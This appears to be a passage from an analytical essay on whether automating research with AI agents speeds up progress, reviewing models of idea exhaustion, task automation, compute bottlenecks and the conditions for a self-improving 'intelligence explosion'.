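Cunningham and Shetty assume that people search the whole tree at random, even after agents have cleared the lower branches. They say it is unclear how much this matters, but it could matter a great deal. If people knew which improvements agents could find, they could look only for the other 40 per cent. If the same effort then covered only 40 per cent of the space, they would find each remaining improvement 2.5 times as fast, and the agents' one-time contribution would become a lasting speed-up in human research. People do direct their search to some extent. One speedrun contributor METR interviewed rarely reads papers because he prefers to look for odd ideas they don't cover.

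The model also leaves out the cost of experiments. In METR's runs, experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' spending. METR thinks its agents wasted computing power and that a better set-up would make them cheaper without much increasing the best speed-up they reached. For larger models, where a single test can cost millions of dollars, computing power for experiments could be a much tighter limit.

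The assumption that human discoveries create no new work for agents looks the weakest. Muon was a human invention, and one of the small gains GPT-5.5 found on the speedrun came partly from delaying a step in Muon's training schedule. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries can create such work. If each human discovery allowed agents to make half an additional improvement on average, and they made it at once, each dollar of human research would yield 1.5 times as many improvements as before. That gain would last as long as people kept making discoveries, even if the agents never improved.

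Machine discoveries can also open up new work. Quanta Magazine describes a solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

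## Distance, crowding and the opening of new fields

How much one solution helps with other problems depends on how closely they are related. Kortum's model leaves this out, because a draw from his pool carries no information about the other ideas in it. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) give every question a position, so that each answer improves people's estimates of the answers to nearby questions. Their example is protein structure. Biologists have worked out more than 150,000 structures by experiment, and because proteins with similar sequences tend to have similar shapes, each new structure helps to predict others.

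### Near questions and distant ones

In the model, questions lie along a line and their answers follow a random path (a Brownian motion), so neighbouring questions have nearly the same answer. Beyond the last known answer, uncertainty, measured as variance, grows in proportion to distance. At the same distance, it is smaller inside a gap between two known answers, because both constrain the path. At distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the variance is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

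Let one unit be the distance at which a single known answer stops giving a useful estimate. A question is worth 1 when people know its answer exactly, and its value falls steadily to zero as the variance rises to 1. An answer *d* units beyond the frontier creates a gap of length *d* with an average variance of *d*/6, so for distances up to 4 units its benefit is

$$V(d) = d\left(1 - \frac{d}{6}\right)$$

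Answering a question very close to existing knowledge adds little, while answering a very distant one leaves a gap too wide for good estimates. The benefit is largest at a distance of 3 units, where it is 1.5.

Researchers also choose how hard to search, and the effort needed for a given chance of success is proportional to the variance. The last column of the table gives the chance of success a researcher would choose if the model's cost parameter were one.

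| Question | Benefit | Variance | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units beyond the frontier | 1.5 | 3 | 29% |
| 6 units beyond the frontier | 1.15 | 6 | 12% |
| Middle of a 3-unit gap | 0.75 | 0.75 | 48% |
| Middle of a 6-unit gap | 1.85 | 1.5 | 54% |

Suppose researchers will eventually have answers at 3 and 6 units beyond the old frontier. The total benefit is 3 in either order, but going to 3 first brings more of it early. Going to 6 first lets the next researcher work in the middle of a 6-unit gap, with a 54 per cent chance of success, whereas someone starting from 3 must go another 3 units beyond the frontier, with a 29 per cent chance. However, the initial step to 6 succeeds only 12 per cent of the time unless someone funds more effort.

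Carnehl and Schneider find that such moonshots are worthwhile when the funder is patient and research costs are intermediate. If research is very cheap, later researchers succeed without the help, and if it is very expensive, they hardly try even with it. The funder also has to reward success, not just cover costs, because a researcher at the frontier with no costs would still choose the largest immediate benefit, which is 3 units away. Left alone, researchers who go beyond the frontier stop 2 to 3 units past it.

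The model also predicts that progress eventually stops. Once one researcher fails, the next has the same knowledge, picks the same question, searches the same range of answers and fails too. Human researchers differ too much for this to be realistic. Copies of one AI model that read the same papers are more likely to repeat each other's failures, though they could avoid this by recording what failed.

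### What an open frontier does to beta

Carnehl and Schneider think of the line as a single mature discipline, but it never ends. To see how much this matters, let *A* be the total value of what people know, and let each unit of research effort yield one discovery. On an open line, every 3-unit step adds 1.5 to *A*, however much people already know, so β is 1. Now suppose the field ends after 60 units. Once researchers have an answer every 3 units, they can only fill the gaps between them.

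| Discoveries | Value, open line | β, open line | Value, closed field | β, closed field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| 40 | 60 | 1 | 45 | 7 |
| 80 | 120 | 1 | 52.5 | 15 |

The researchers and their methods are the same in both cases. In the closed field, further search can at most double the value reached after 20 discoveries. Someone who estimated β while the line was open would have no warning of this limit.

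AI tools that estimate unknown answers from known ones are most useful for questions that lie between known answers, so they might keep researchers working on those questions. The economist Joshua Gans modelled such tools in two papers from 2025. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports his finding that weak or moderate AI makes work in well-understood areas easier and draws scientists to it, and that only sufficiently capable AI moves them towards more novel questions. Modest AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find, while highly capable AI can slow it, because scientists spread out and leave knowledge sparser.

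The evidence they review is also mixed. Hao and colleagues' study of AI use in the natural sciences also found that the range of topics had shrunk by 4.63 per cent. Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research increased on proteins with previously unknown structures, relative to those with known structures. A tool that predicts from existing data can evidently either narrow the range of research or draw attention to less-explored subjects.

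### Why firms might reach less far

Bazzichi and colleagues ask the same question about firms that combine ideas from different fields. Distant combinations succeed less often but improve technology more. A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation replaces its product, so it cares how soon that will happen.

In their model, AI helps with combinations at every distance, and proportionally more with distant ones. In the baseline simulation, going from distance 1 to distance 2 raises the improvement in technology from a factor of 2 to about 2.5. It cuts the rate of discovery by 63 per cent without AI, but by 32 per cent when AI does 80 per cent of research tasks. On these numbers alone, firms should try more distant combinations as automation spreads.

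Competition makes distant discoveries less attractive, because they open up more possibilities for other firms, which enter and replace the innovator sooner. AI speeds up these firms too. In the baseline, the distance firms choose rises until AI does about 80 per cent of the tasks and then falls, though growth keeps rising because innovations come more often. With larger gains from distance, more openings for rivals and less congestion among them, distance peaks at 25 per cent automation, and automation beyond about 70 per cent slows growth.

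These percentages illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts, since the parameters are not estimated from data. The reversal also depends on the assumption that distant discoveries open more opportunities for rivals than near ones do. Without that assumption, more automation would never shorten the distance. Even then, firms might not reach far enough. Bazzichi and colleagues show that, with automation and the number of firms held fixed, a somewhat longer distance would be better for society whenever an innovation raises knowledge by less than 172 per cent, which must be true of nearly all innovations. Firms stop short because they gain nothing from the later discoveries that build on theirs.

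The model leaves out exhaustion (β is zero, as in Romer's equation), so firms that choose short distances do so despite an unlimited supply of distant combinations. It applies less well to universities, where researchers don't depend on keeping a monopoly.

### Do AI-generated ideas really stay close together?

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* is the largest direct measurement of how far machine-generated ideas reach. It covers 219,655 ideas from five agent frameworks (the programs that organise a model's work) and five language models, across 155 research areas. Each run began with the titles and abstracts of five related papers. Software converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The distance between two texts was the angle between their embeddings.

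The AI ideas were less varied than human papers and stayed closer to their starting point. Their average distance from the centre of the five starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Only 10.5 per cent of the AI ideas included a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4 per cent included a new method.

The choice of language model explains little of how close the ideas stay to the starting papers. Average distance ranges from 0.289 to 0.337 across the five models and from 0.265 to 0.382 across the frameworks. The lowest framework average comes from a single prompt that asks for an idea "grounded in the literature above" and allows no further searching. The highest, which is most of the way to the human figure, comes from Agent Laboratory, whose prompt asks for something "very innovative and unlike anything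 seen before".

Yet Agent Laboratory's ideas were also the most tightly clustered of any framework's. Its prompt may explain this too, because it requires the agents to specify which machine-learning models and data sets to use, whatever the field. That instruction would move a proposal about pancreatic cancer and one about forest governance away from their starting papers and towards machine learning. One model also proposed a wide spread of directions when given different researchers' backgrounds, which again suggests that prompts matter a great deal.

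The comparison with people is also not quite fair, because a later paper may cite one of the five for a minor point and be about something else, whereas the agents had to build on all five. A proposal that draws on five papers will tend to resemble their average, and averages differ from one another less than single papers do. This could explain why the proposals were close to the source papers and to one another, even if the model is capable of more original ones. A better test would give human researchers the same five abstracts and instructions.

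Embeddings can also pick up similarities of format and style. A measure based on keywords avoids some of that problem and gives a similar result. AI ideas covered 28.5 per cent of the following year's most common research keywords, while later human papers covered 36.5 per cent. But Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the open models, had the highest coverage of the five models, and its ideas also moved furthest from the starting papers. It is unlikely to have been the best researcher of the five, so these scores are probably a poor measure of research ability. GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the study, produced the most tightly clustered ideas.

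The clustering appears with every model and every framework, so it is probably at least partly real. How much of it would remain under different prompts is unknown.

### Counting the ideas in a field

People can also crowd together. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that a successful approach attracts so many researchers that it uses up the variety its successor would have come from. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. Attention became more concentrated on a few keywords from 2017, when the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) appeared. The Gini coefficient of attention, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, had been flat for decades but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years. Of 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, systems and theory,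 54 per cent ended in AI.

To count ideas, the team treated each noun in a title or abstract as one idea. A noun becomes an active idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two successive years, and it dies after three years below that standard. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of active ideas, borrowing the notion of carrying capacity from ecology:

$$L(t) = n_0 + \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

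Here *n*₀ is the number of ideas inherited from the previous period, *K* is how many more ideas the field can hold, *k* is the speed of growth and *t*₀ is the year of fastest growth. After a saturation year, the fitted count decays exponentially below the curve. Lu and colleagues fitted this model separately to the years before 2012, to 2012–2017 and to the years since. The image-recognition system AlexNet began the deep-learning boom in 2012. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number of active ideas then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. The count also seems to be bending down in the era of large language models, but the team cautions that the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim.

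The estimated ceilings deserve little weight. The full curve has six parameters, and there are at most six yearly counts for 2012–2017, so the curve could fit almost any pattern in them.

A steeper fall after a bigger boom could also come from the way the nouns are counted. Suppose 1,000 new nouns normally appear each year and 30 per cent of them soon drop out of use. If a breakthrough brings 4,000 in one year, 1,200 of those will later drop out. By then the number of new nouns may be back to 1,000 a year, so the total in use falls by 200, even though new ideas are arriving as fast as before the boom. Short-lived names for systems and data sets would have this effect.

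Nouns are a rough proxy for ideas. "Attention" was an ordinary word long before it named the central mechanism of the Transformer, so an important idea can enter a field without a new noun. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with noun phrases, which answers part of this objection, but neither count measures what an idea achieves. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over the years of the supposed exhaustion. Progress on that scale would be hard to explain if the stock of active nouns tracked the supply of useful ideas.

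Lu and colleagues could reply that concentration delays the next breakthrough, so improvements to the present approach don't count against their argument. That may be right, but in their own history the Transformer arrived after the decline that followed AlexNet, so a depleted vocabulary did not prevent a larger breakthrough. Three breakthroughs are too few to show whether concentration delays the next one. The finding that attention has narrowed is much firmer than the inference that ideas are running out.

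### When new fields don't open on schedule

The claim that fields fill up and new ones replace them, which doesn't depend on counting nouns, matters for any forecast that uses a fixed β. Suppose each field allows a tenfold improvement in technology and a new field opens every ten years. If researchers take the full ten years to work through each field, technology grows by about 26 per cent a year. If effort has also been growing at 26 per cent, a forecaster who sees only the totals will estimate that the return to research, *r*, is 1.

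If machines increase research effort tenfold and *r* = 1, the forecaster expects technology to end up permanently at ten times its old path. But if a new field still opens only every ten years, researchers finish each one in a year and then wait for the next. Technology reaches nearly eight times its old path after the first year, but this lead disappears by the tenth. If the extra research makes fields open twice as often, technology grows tenfold every five years, or 58 per cent a year. This is a large gain, but it differs from the permanent tenfold lead in the forecast.

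Bloom and colleagues' β for the whole economy comes from decades in which computing grew from almost nothing into a major industry, so it already includes the contribution of new fields. Fixing β therefore assumes that new fields will keep opening as they did in the past, and that they will open faster as research speeds up. The apple-picking model has the opposite limitation, since faster agents clear the tree sooner but never get a new one.

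More search in existing fields may help open new ones, but nothing in these models guarantees it. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, researchers take short steps unless someone rewards long ones, and in Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms don't go as far as would be best for society. Some fields also have to wait for instruments. Scientists had been developing cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, since the 1970s, but it became a standard method in structural biology only in the 2010s, when better detectors and image processing brought it close to atomic resolution.

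Lu and colleagues repeated their count for structural biology and found that this instrument produced many new nouns. AlphaFold produced fewer, but a much larger rise in *active* nouns. They attribute the difference to old lines of work that became possible again once researchers could predict protein structures that microscopy had not solved. If so, AI can reopen abandoned parts of a field even when it adds few new concepts. The number of new nouns has been rising again since 2024. Lu and colleagues tentatively credit language models, but the cause has not been established.

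## Automating research one task at a time

AlphaFold made one step of structural biology nearly effortless and left the others to people. Most of the models covered so far can't represent this, because they add human and machine work together into a single *R*, so enough machines can always make up for too few people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) instead treat output as a combination of many tasks, and machines take over a growing share α (alpha) of them. (The two Joneses are Benjamin, of the burden of knowledge, and Charles, of the growth equation.) Applied to research, their model implies that the tasks left to people can limit total output however good the machines become. Growth may then depend, in their words, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

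### A ceiling on the speed-up

Suppose research consists of a great many tasks, each of which would take an equal share of researchers' time if people did everything. If *r*(*i*) is the amount of work done on task *i*, total research effort is

$$R = \left( \int_0^1 r(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} \, di \right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. When σ is zero, it can't, and *R* equals the amount of work on the scarcest task, just as a factory with four million wheels and ten engines can build only ten cars. When σ is between zero and one, every task is still essential, but plenty of one partly makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is above one, researchers could do without some tasks.

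Without machines, *L* researchers spread themselves evenly and *R* equals *L*. Now let machines do unlimited work on a share α of the tasks. With σ below one, the exponent inside the integral is negative, so unlimited work on a task adds zero to the integral. The researchers move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets *L*/(1 − α). This leaves

$$R = \left[ (1-\alpha) \left( \frac{L}{1-\alpha} \right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} \right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = L \, (1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

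The factor after *L* is the largest speed-up that machines can bring while people keep a share 1 − α of the tasks.

| Share automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

The last column uses the value Tadepalli (2026) chose when he applied the model to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. At 90 per cent automation, a factor of 10 comes from people concentrating on a tenth of the tasks, and a further factor of 37 comes from the abundance of work on the automated tasks. The factor of 10 depends on researchers being able to switch tasks. If they were specialists who couldn't, unlimited machine labour would produce no gain at σ = 0.

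A forecast can depend on σ as much as on the share automated. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 lifts the ceiling tenfold, as much as automating nine-tenths of the remaining tasks would at σ = 0. A tenfold speed-up requires automating at least 90 per cent of tasks if σ is 0, 80 per cent if it is 0.3 and 59 per cent if it is 0.61. Tadepalli's range for σ is 0 to 0.83, which gives ceilings from 10 to about 760,000 at 90 per cent automation, so the ceiling would be very uncertain even if α were known exactly.

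α is also hard to infer from published figures. In this model, it is the share of researchers' time that the automated tasks used to take. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code, which is a share of code rather than of time. If writing code had taken 40 per cent of researchers' time and Claude now did 80 per cent of that work, α would be 0.32 rather than 0.8, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be about 2.

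The ceiling also matters only once machine labour is plentiful. If α = 0.9 and machines supply ten times as much labour as people, total effort is 10 to 11 times what people alone could supply, whether σ is 0 or 0.61. If machines supply a thousand times as much labour as people, the multiple is 10 at σ = 0, 92 at σ = 0.5 and about 207 at σ = 0.61. A laboratory in the early stages of automation would therefore learn almost nothing about σ from its own rate of progress.

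All these figures are for research effort, and how much a rise in effort improves technology depends on the return to research, *r*. For the whole economy, *r* is about 0.3, so a permanent tenfold rise in effort eventually doubles technology, and a 370-fold rise multiplies it by only about six. The disagreement over σ therefore matters less in fields where ideas are hard to find.

### Better machines or more tasks

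In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) has the laboratory divide a fixed budget between people and machines, and asks how much faster it progresses per dollar as the machines improve. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. About a third of R&D spending goes to things other than labour, so he starts with a machine share *s* of one-third. Most of his examples set σ at 0.5.

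If machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

$$(1 - s)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

which is 2.25 in his example. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, since no software replaces a telescope, the factor falls to 1.44. Another possibility is that the machines get no better but take over every human task. If they were doing half of all tasks before, that also speeds up progress by a factor of 2.25. The gain is so small because machines that do half the tasks for a third of the money are only moderately cheaper than people.

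Much larger gains require both changes at once. If AI takes over 90 per cent of what researchers now do and becomes infinitely good at it, the maximum gain is a factor of 225. This is the 100 in the table above multiplied by 2.25 for the tasks machines already did. If AI takes over 25 per cent, the maximum is a factor of 4.

Jones sets a tenfold acceleration as his threshold for "transformative" AI, because the industrial revolution raised growth by a factor of 10 to 20. At σ = 0.5, AI must take over about half of the human tasks to reach that threshold, however capable it is. If it takes over 60 per cent of them, it must also become roughly a hundred times as productive, and if it takes over 80 per cent, roughly ten times. Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Millions of such geniuses would fall short of a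 tenfold acceleration if more than half of researchers' tasks couldn't be done on a computer.

The value of 0.5 is roughly the σ implied for the median field in a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But the study varied the people working on a project, and colleagues' contributions may combine differently from the way a machine's work combines with a person's. Jones thinks the same principles apply to both.

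He also points out that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. This is decent evidence that σ is below one, but it can't narrow the value much further. If such calculations had taken 5 per cent of the budget, making them free and instant would have sped up economics by 11 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 67 per cent at σ = 0.9, and nobody measures the progress of economics well enough to tell these apart.

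Jones would rather estimate both numbers field by field. Benchmarks could help, but most report a simple average, which hides the bottlenecks. If every project has ten essential steps, a model that does nine perfectly and always fails the tenth scores 90 per cent but finishes no projects. He suggests building on tests such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. He also suggests then varying the inputs to see how the result changes.

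### Seventy years of past automation

Machines have been taking over tasks for a long time, so past automation might show how much the tasks still done by people hold back growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies this question using US data going back to 1950. In its model, people and machines each have their own productivity at each task, and a firm switches a task to machines once they are cheaper.

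When a task switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines improve faster than people would have. If they improve 3 per cent a year faster, they do the task at half the human cost after about 23 years. By the same reasoning, research changes little on the day an AI agent first matches a researcher's cost at some task, and the pace at which agents improve after that matters much more.

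Productivity in US private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that changes in human work, together with everything else unrelated to machines, lowered this rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Machines earned 35 per cent of income, so they must have improved about 3.7 percentage points a year faster than people to account for the rest. If firms had kept machines to the tasks they did in 1950, productivity growth would have been 87 per cent lower. This is consistent with Benjamin Jones's calculations, in which improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping and most of the benefit comes from giving them more tasks.

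The estimates are fragile, though. No statistical office records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate it, which they call a "heroic measurement". They also had to assume that firms first automate the tasks where labour is expensive. The March version of the paper puts machines' lead over people at 3 points a year or more and warns that its numbers may change. A February abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave at least 5 points, on a slightly different comparison.

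They set σ at 0.3. One piece of evidence that σ is below one is that the share of income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, even as computers became far more powerful and widespread. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its falling price would have led firms to spend a larger share of their income on it.

The figure of 0.3 comes from a survey of studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are an upper bound on σ, because they include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines, which enters the model separately as a rise in α. Tadepalli took his 0.61 from an economic model by Epoch AI, and notes that models of this kind draw on the same sort of estimates. If Jones and Tonetti are right, 0.61 is probably too high, and the ceiling for 90 per cent automation is closer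 to 27 than to 370. But none of these studies covered research tasks, which might combine quite differently from the tasks in a car plant.

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which research improves machines and machines take over more of the research. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, a result that should not be taken literally. Even then, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last human tasks.

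The first path assumes that AI spreads through research no faster than earlier machines spread through the economy. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that even the fastest scenario has growth of only 13 per cent in 2040, and expects earlier automation to bring it to at least 30 per cent. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. In the formula, the first dispute is about how fast α rises and the second is about σ.

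### Steps that have to wait for each other

The task model lets all tasks proceed at the same time, but a researcher often can't choose the next experiment before seeing the result of the last. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues that this is especially true of novel steps, which form a sequence that extra agents can't shorten. Liang borrows Amdahl's law from computing. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among any number of processors and the rest must run in sequence, the job can run at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast.

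If 90 per cent of scientific work is routine and 10 per cent is a chain of insights, automating the routine part can speed up research at most tenfold, the same as the task model's ceiling at σ = 0. Liang uses this limit to explain why Amodei expects AI to compress a century of biology into five to ten years rather than months. But the 90 per cent is an assumption, and if 99 per cent of the work were routine, the same formula would allow a century of biology in one year.

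Liang also claims that human effort grows in proportion to the size of a job if a fixed fraction of its decisions is novel. If that fraction is 10 per cent, a job with 1,000 decisions needs 100 human answers and a job with 2,000 needs 200. A better agent lowers the fraction, but doubling the job still doubles the human work. Liang acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumptions and that the paper's simulations don't prove it. The conclusion would fail if agents learned from each answer. If the chance that an agent needs help were inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, 1,000 decisions would need about seven answers and 2,000 about eight.

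Even when the steps of a project must happen in order, researchers can search for each step in parallel. Suppose a project needs ten insights in order, each attempt at one takes a week, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. A single researcher needs about 200 weeks. A hundred researchers trying different ideas have a 99 per cent chance of finding each insight in its first week, so they finish in about ten weeks. The sequence becomes the limit only at that point, and adding a thousand more people or agents saves almost no time.

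The benefit of parallel search therefore depends on whether attempts fail through bad luck or because the problem is beyond the model's ability. GPT-6 Astra's repeated failures on most of the Erdős problems are some evidence of the latter. A different model might succeed where more copies fail. Liang accepts that a system thinking a hundred times as fast as a person could get through a year of successive insights in a few days. The need to reach insights in sequence limits the benefit of extra copies without comparably limiting the benefit of faster or better models.

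GPT-6 Astra also solved five open problems without anyone supplying the novel steps. Liang's model exempts such cases because a person can state the goal once and a computer can check the answer. That exemption might cover much of AI research. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, has a fixed target and is timed, although its maintainer still had to judge which of the agents' changes were worth keeping.

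The evidence Liang cites doesn't test the sequence directly. In a METR trial from 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on their own projects and took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Liang attributes the slowdown to the novelty of the work, which is possible, but clumsy tools would have had the same effect. The trial used tools from early 2025. When METR tried to repeat it in 2026, the results were unreliable because programmers refused to work without AI.

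The tasks left to people may include choosing what to study and judging the results. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two projects in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions. The original authors rejected both results. In the task model, when σ is below one, output is zero if any share of the tasks goes undone, so agents could take over nearly all the working hours and still produce nothing usable. Two projects are too few to tell how often this happens.

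### Can researchers replace computing power?

Experimental compute may also be scarce. AI researchers, human or machine, need it to test their ideas, and if a laboratory's supply is fixed, extra researchers may have to wait for it. Here, σ describes how easily research labour can replace compute. With more thought, researchers might use less compute by choosing better experiments or by getting the same information from smaller ones.

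Suppose computing power accounts for half of a laboratory's research budget, and AI then supplies unlimited free research labour while computing power stays fixed. The effect on research effort depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. Research effort doesn't rise if σ = 0, doubles if σ = 0.5, rises 512-fold if σ = 0.9, and grows without limit if σ is 1 or more.

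Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what AI companies bought. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the companies minimise their costs, then

$$\ln \frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln \frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where *K* is experimental compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is their pay and *p* is the price of computing. When computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to pay, a company uses σ per cent more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power.

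The second specification uses the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest models instead of raw computing power. As those models grow, so does the computing power needed to test an idea at that scale. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

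Both estimates are meant to explain why companies' spending on computing grew relative to their spending on staff. On the first view, companies were switching to the cheaper input, since the price of a unit of computation fell sharply compared with pay. The second view is based on the cost of a full-scale experiment, which can rise even when computation gets cheaper. If the price of a unit halves while the largest models become ten times as big, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. On this view, companies spent more because these experiments were getting more expensive and they couldn't manage without them.

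The data can't show which view is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental compute, so they applied a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent a third as much on experimental compute as on training, to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second equation's almost perfect fit to the data is weak evidence for it, because training compute appears on both sides. Whitfill and Wu also had to piece together much of the pay data from job postings and salary websites.

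The first estimate is also less robust than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, although they describe the results of their alternative calculations as qualitatively similar. The lower figure is below one, but too close to it to rule out a value slightly above one. The second estimate stays near or below zero in all their checks.

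How well small experiments predict large ones may matter most. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand tests for the price of one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ratio of test size to full scale stays fixed. If AI researchers learned to extrapolate from ever smaller tests, the same computers would support increasing amounts of research, even if σ measured in full-scale experiments is close to zero. But many researchers suspect that some ideas work only in large models, which would make a shortage of computing power much harder to avoid.

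Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI have also argued for experiments. A useful trial could give randomly chosen teams ten times the research labour with the same computing power. If the two inputs start with equal shares of the budget, effective research effort should stay the same at σ = 0, rise 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5 and rise 4.6-fold at σ = 2.58. Other teams would need ten times as much of both inputs, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that the extra researchers had duplicated each other's work. AI agents make such a trial cheaper because experimenters can run as many copies as they want. But the teams would have to work on models of several sizes, because labour might replace computing power easily in small models and hardly at all in the largest ones.

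## When research improves the researcher

A laboratory could also get ten times the research labour without hiring anyone or buying more chips, if better software let the same computers run ten times as many AI researchers. Those researchers could then improve the software again. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) argues that this kind of feedback could leave human intelligence far behind. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same.

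The definition implies the first step but not the explosion. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that is 10 per cent better at research, and the next 10 per cent improvement takes 20 per cent more work. The successor then needs 1.2/1.1 years, or about 13 months, and the machine after that needs more than 14. Progress slows down even though every machine is better than the one before. Good needed the further premise that each improvement increases research ability more than it increases the difficulty of the next improvement.

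### Deriving the condition

The idea production function makes this premise precise. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and let *A* measure how efficiently the software runs, so that doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers. Research effort is then *R* = *cA*, where *c* depends on the hardware, and

$$\dot{A} = \delta (cA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} \quad \text{so} \quad g_A = \delta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

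A higher *A* brings more researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, but it also leaves harder problems, which lowers the growth rate through β. The growth rate rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the return to research *r* is above one.

Each doubling of *A* takes 2 to the power (β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last. With β = 0.8, *r* is 0.75 and each takes 15 per cent longer. The table shows how long *A* takes to reach three levels if the first doubling takes a month.

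| Rise in *A* | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 7.5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1 million times | 11 months | 20 months | 8 years |
| 1 billion times | 13 months | 30 months | 35 years |

These outcomes are very different, but they look similar at first. The first eightfold improvement takes 2.8 months at β = 0.5 and 3.5 months at β = 0.8, a gap that ordinary noise in the data could easily hide.

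Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how forecasters conventionally apply the condition. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it, they take *r* to be above one and expect automated research to accelerate. But the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which can't be calculated from a ratio of growth rates. Halving both in the first example, to 0.3 and 0.25, leaves *r* at 1.2 but makes each doubling only 3 per cent shorter than the last.

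The result also depends on what *A* measures. If doubling *A* made AI research labour four times as useful, because the researchers became more capable as well as more numerous, the growth rate would vary as *A* to the power (2λ − β), and an *r* above one half would be enough. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a model in which *A* is efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that helped more.

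### What the infinity means

At β = 0.5, the doubling times in the example are 1 month, 0.93 months, 0.87 months and so on. Infinitely many of these add up to only about 15 months, so *A* passes every finite level before that point, which mathematicians call a singularity.

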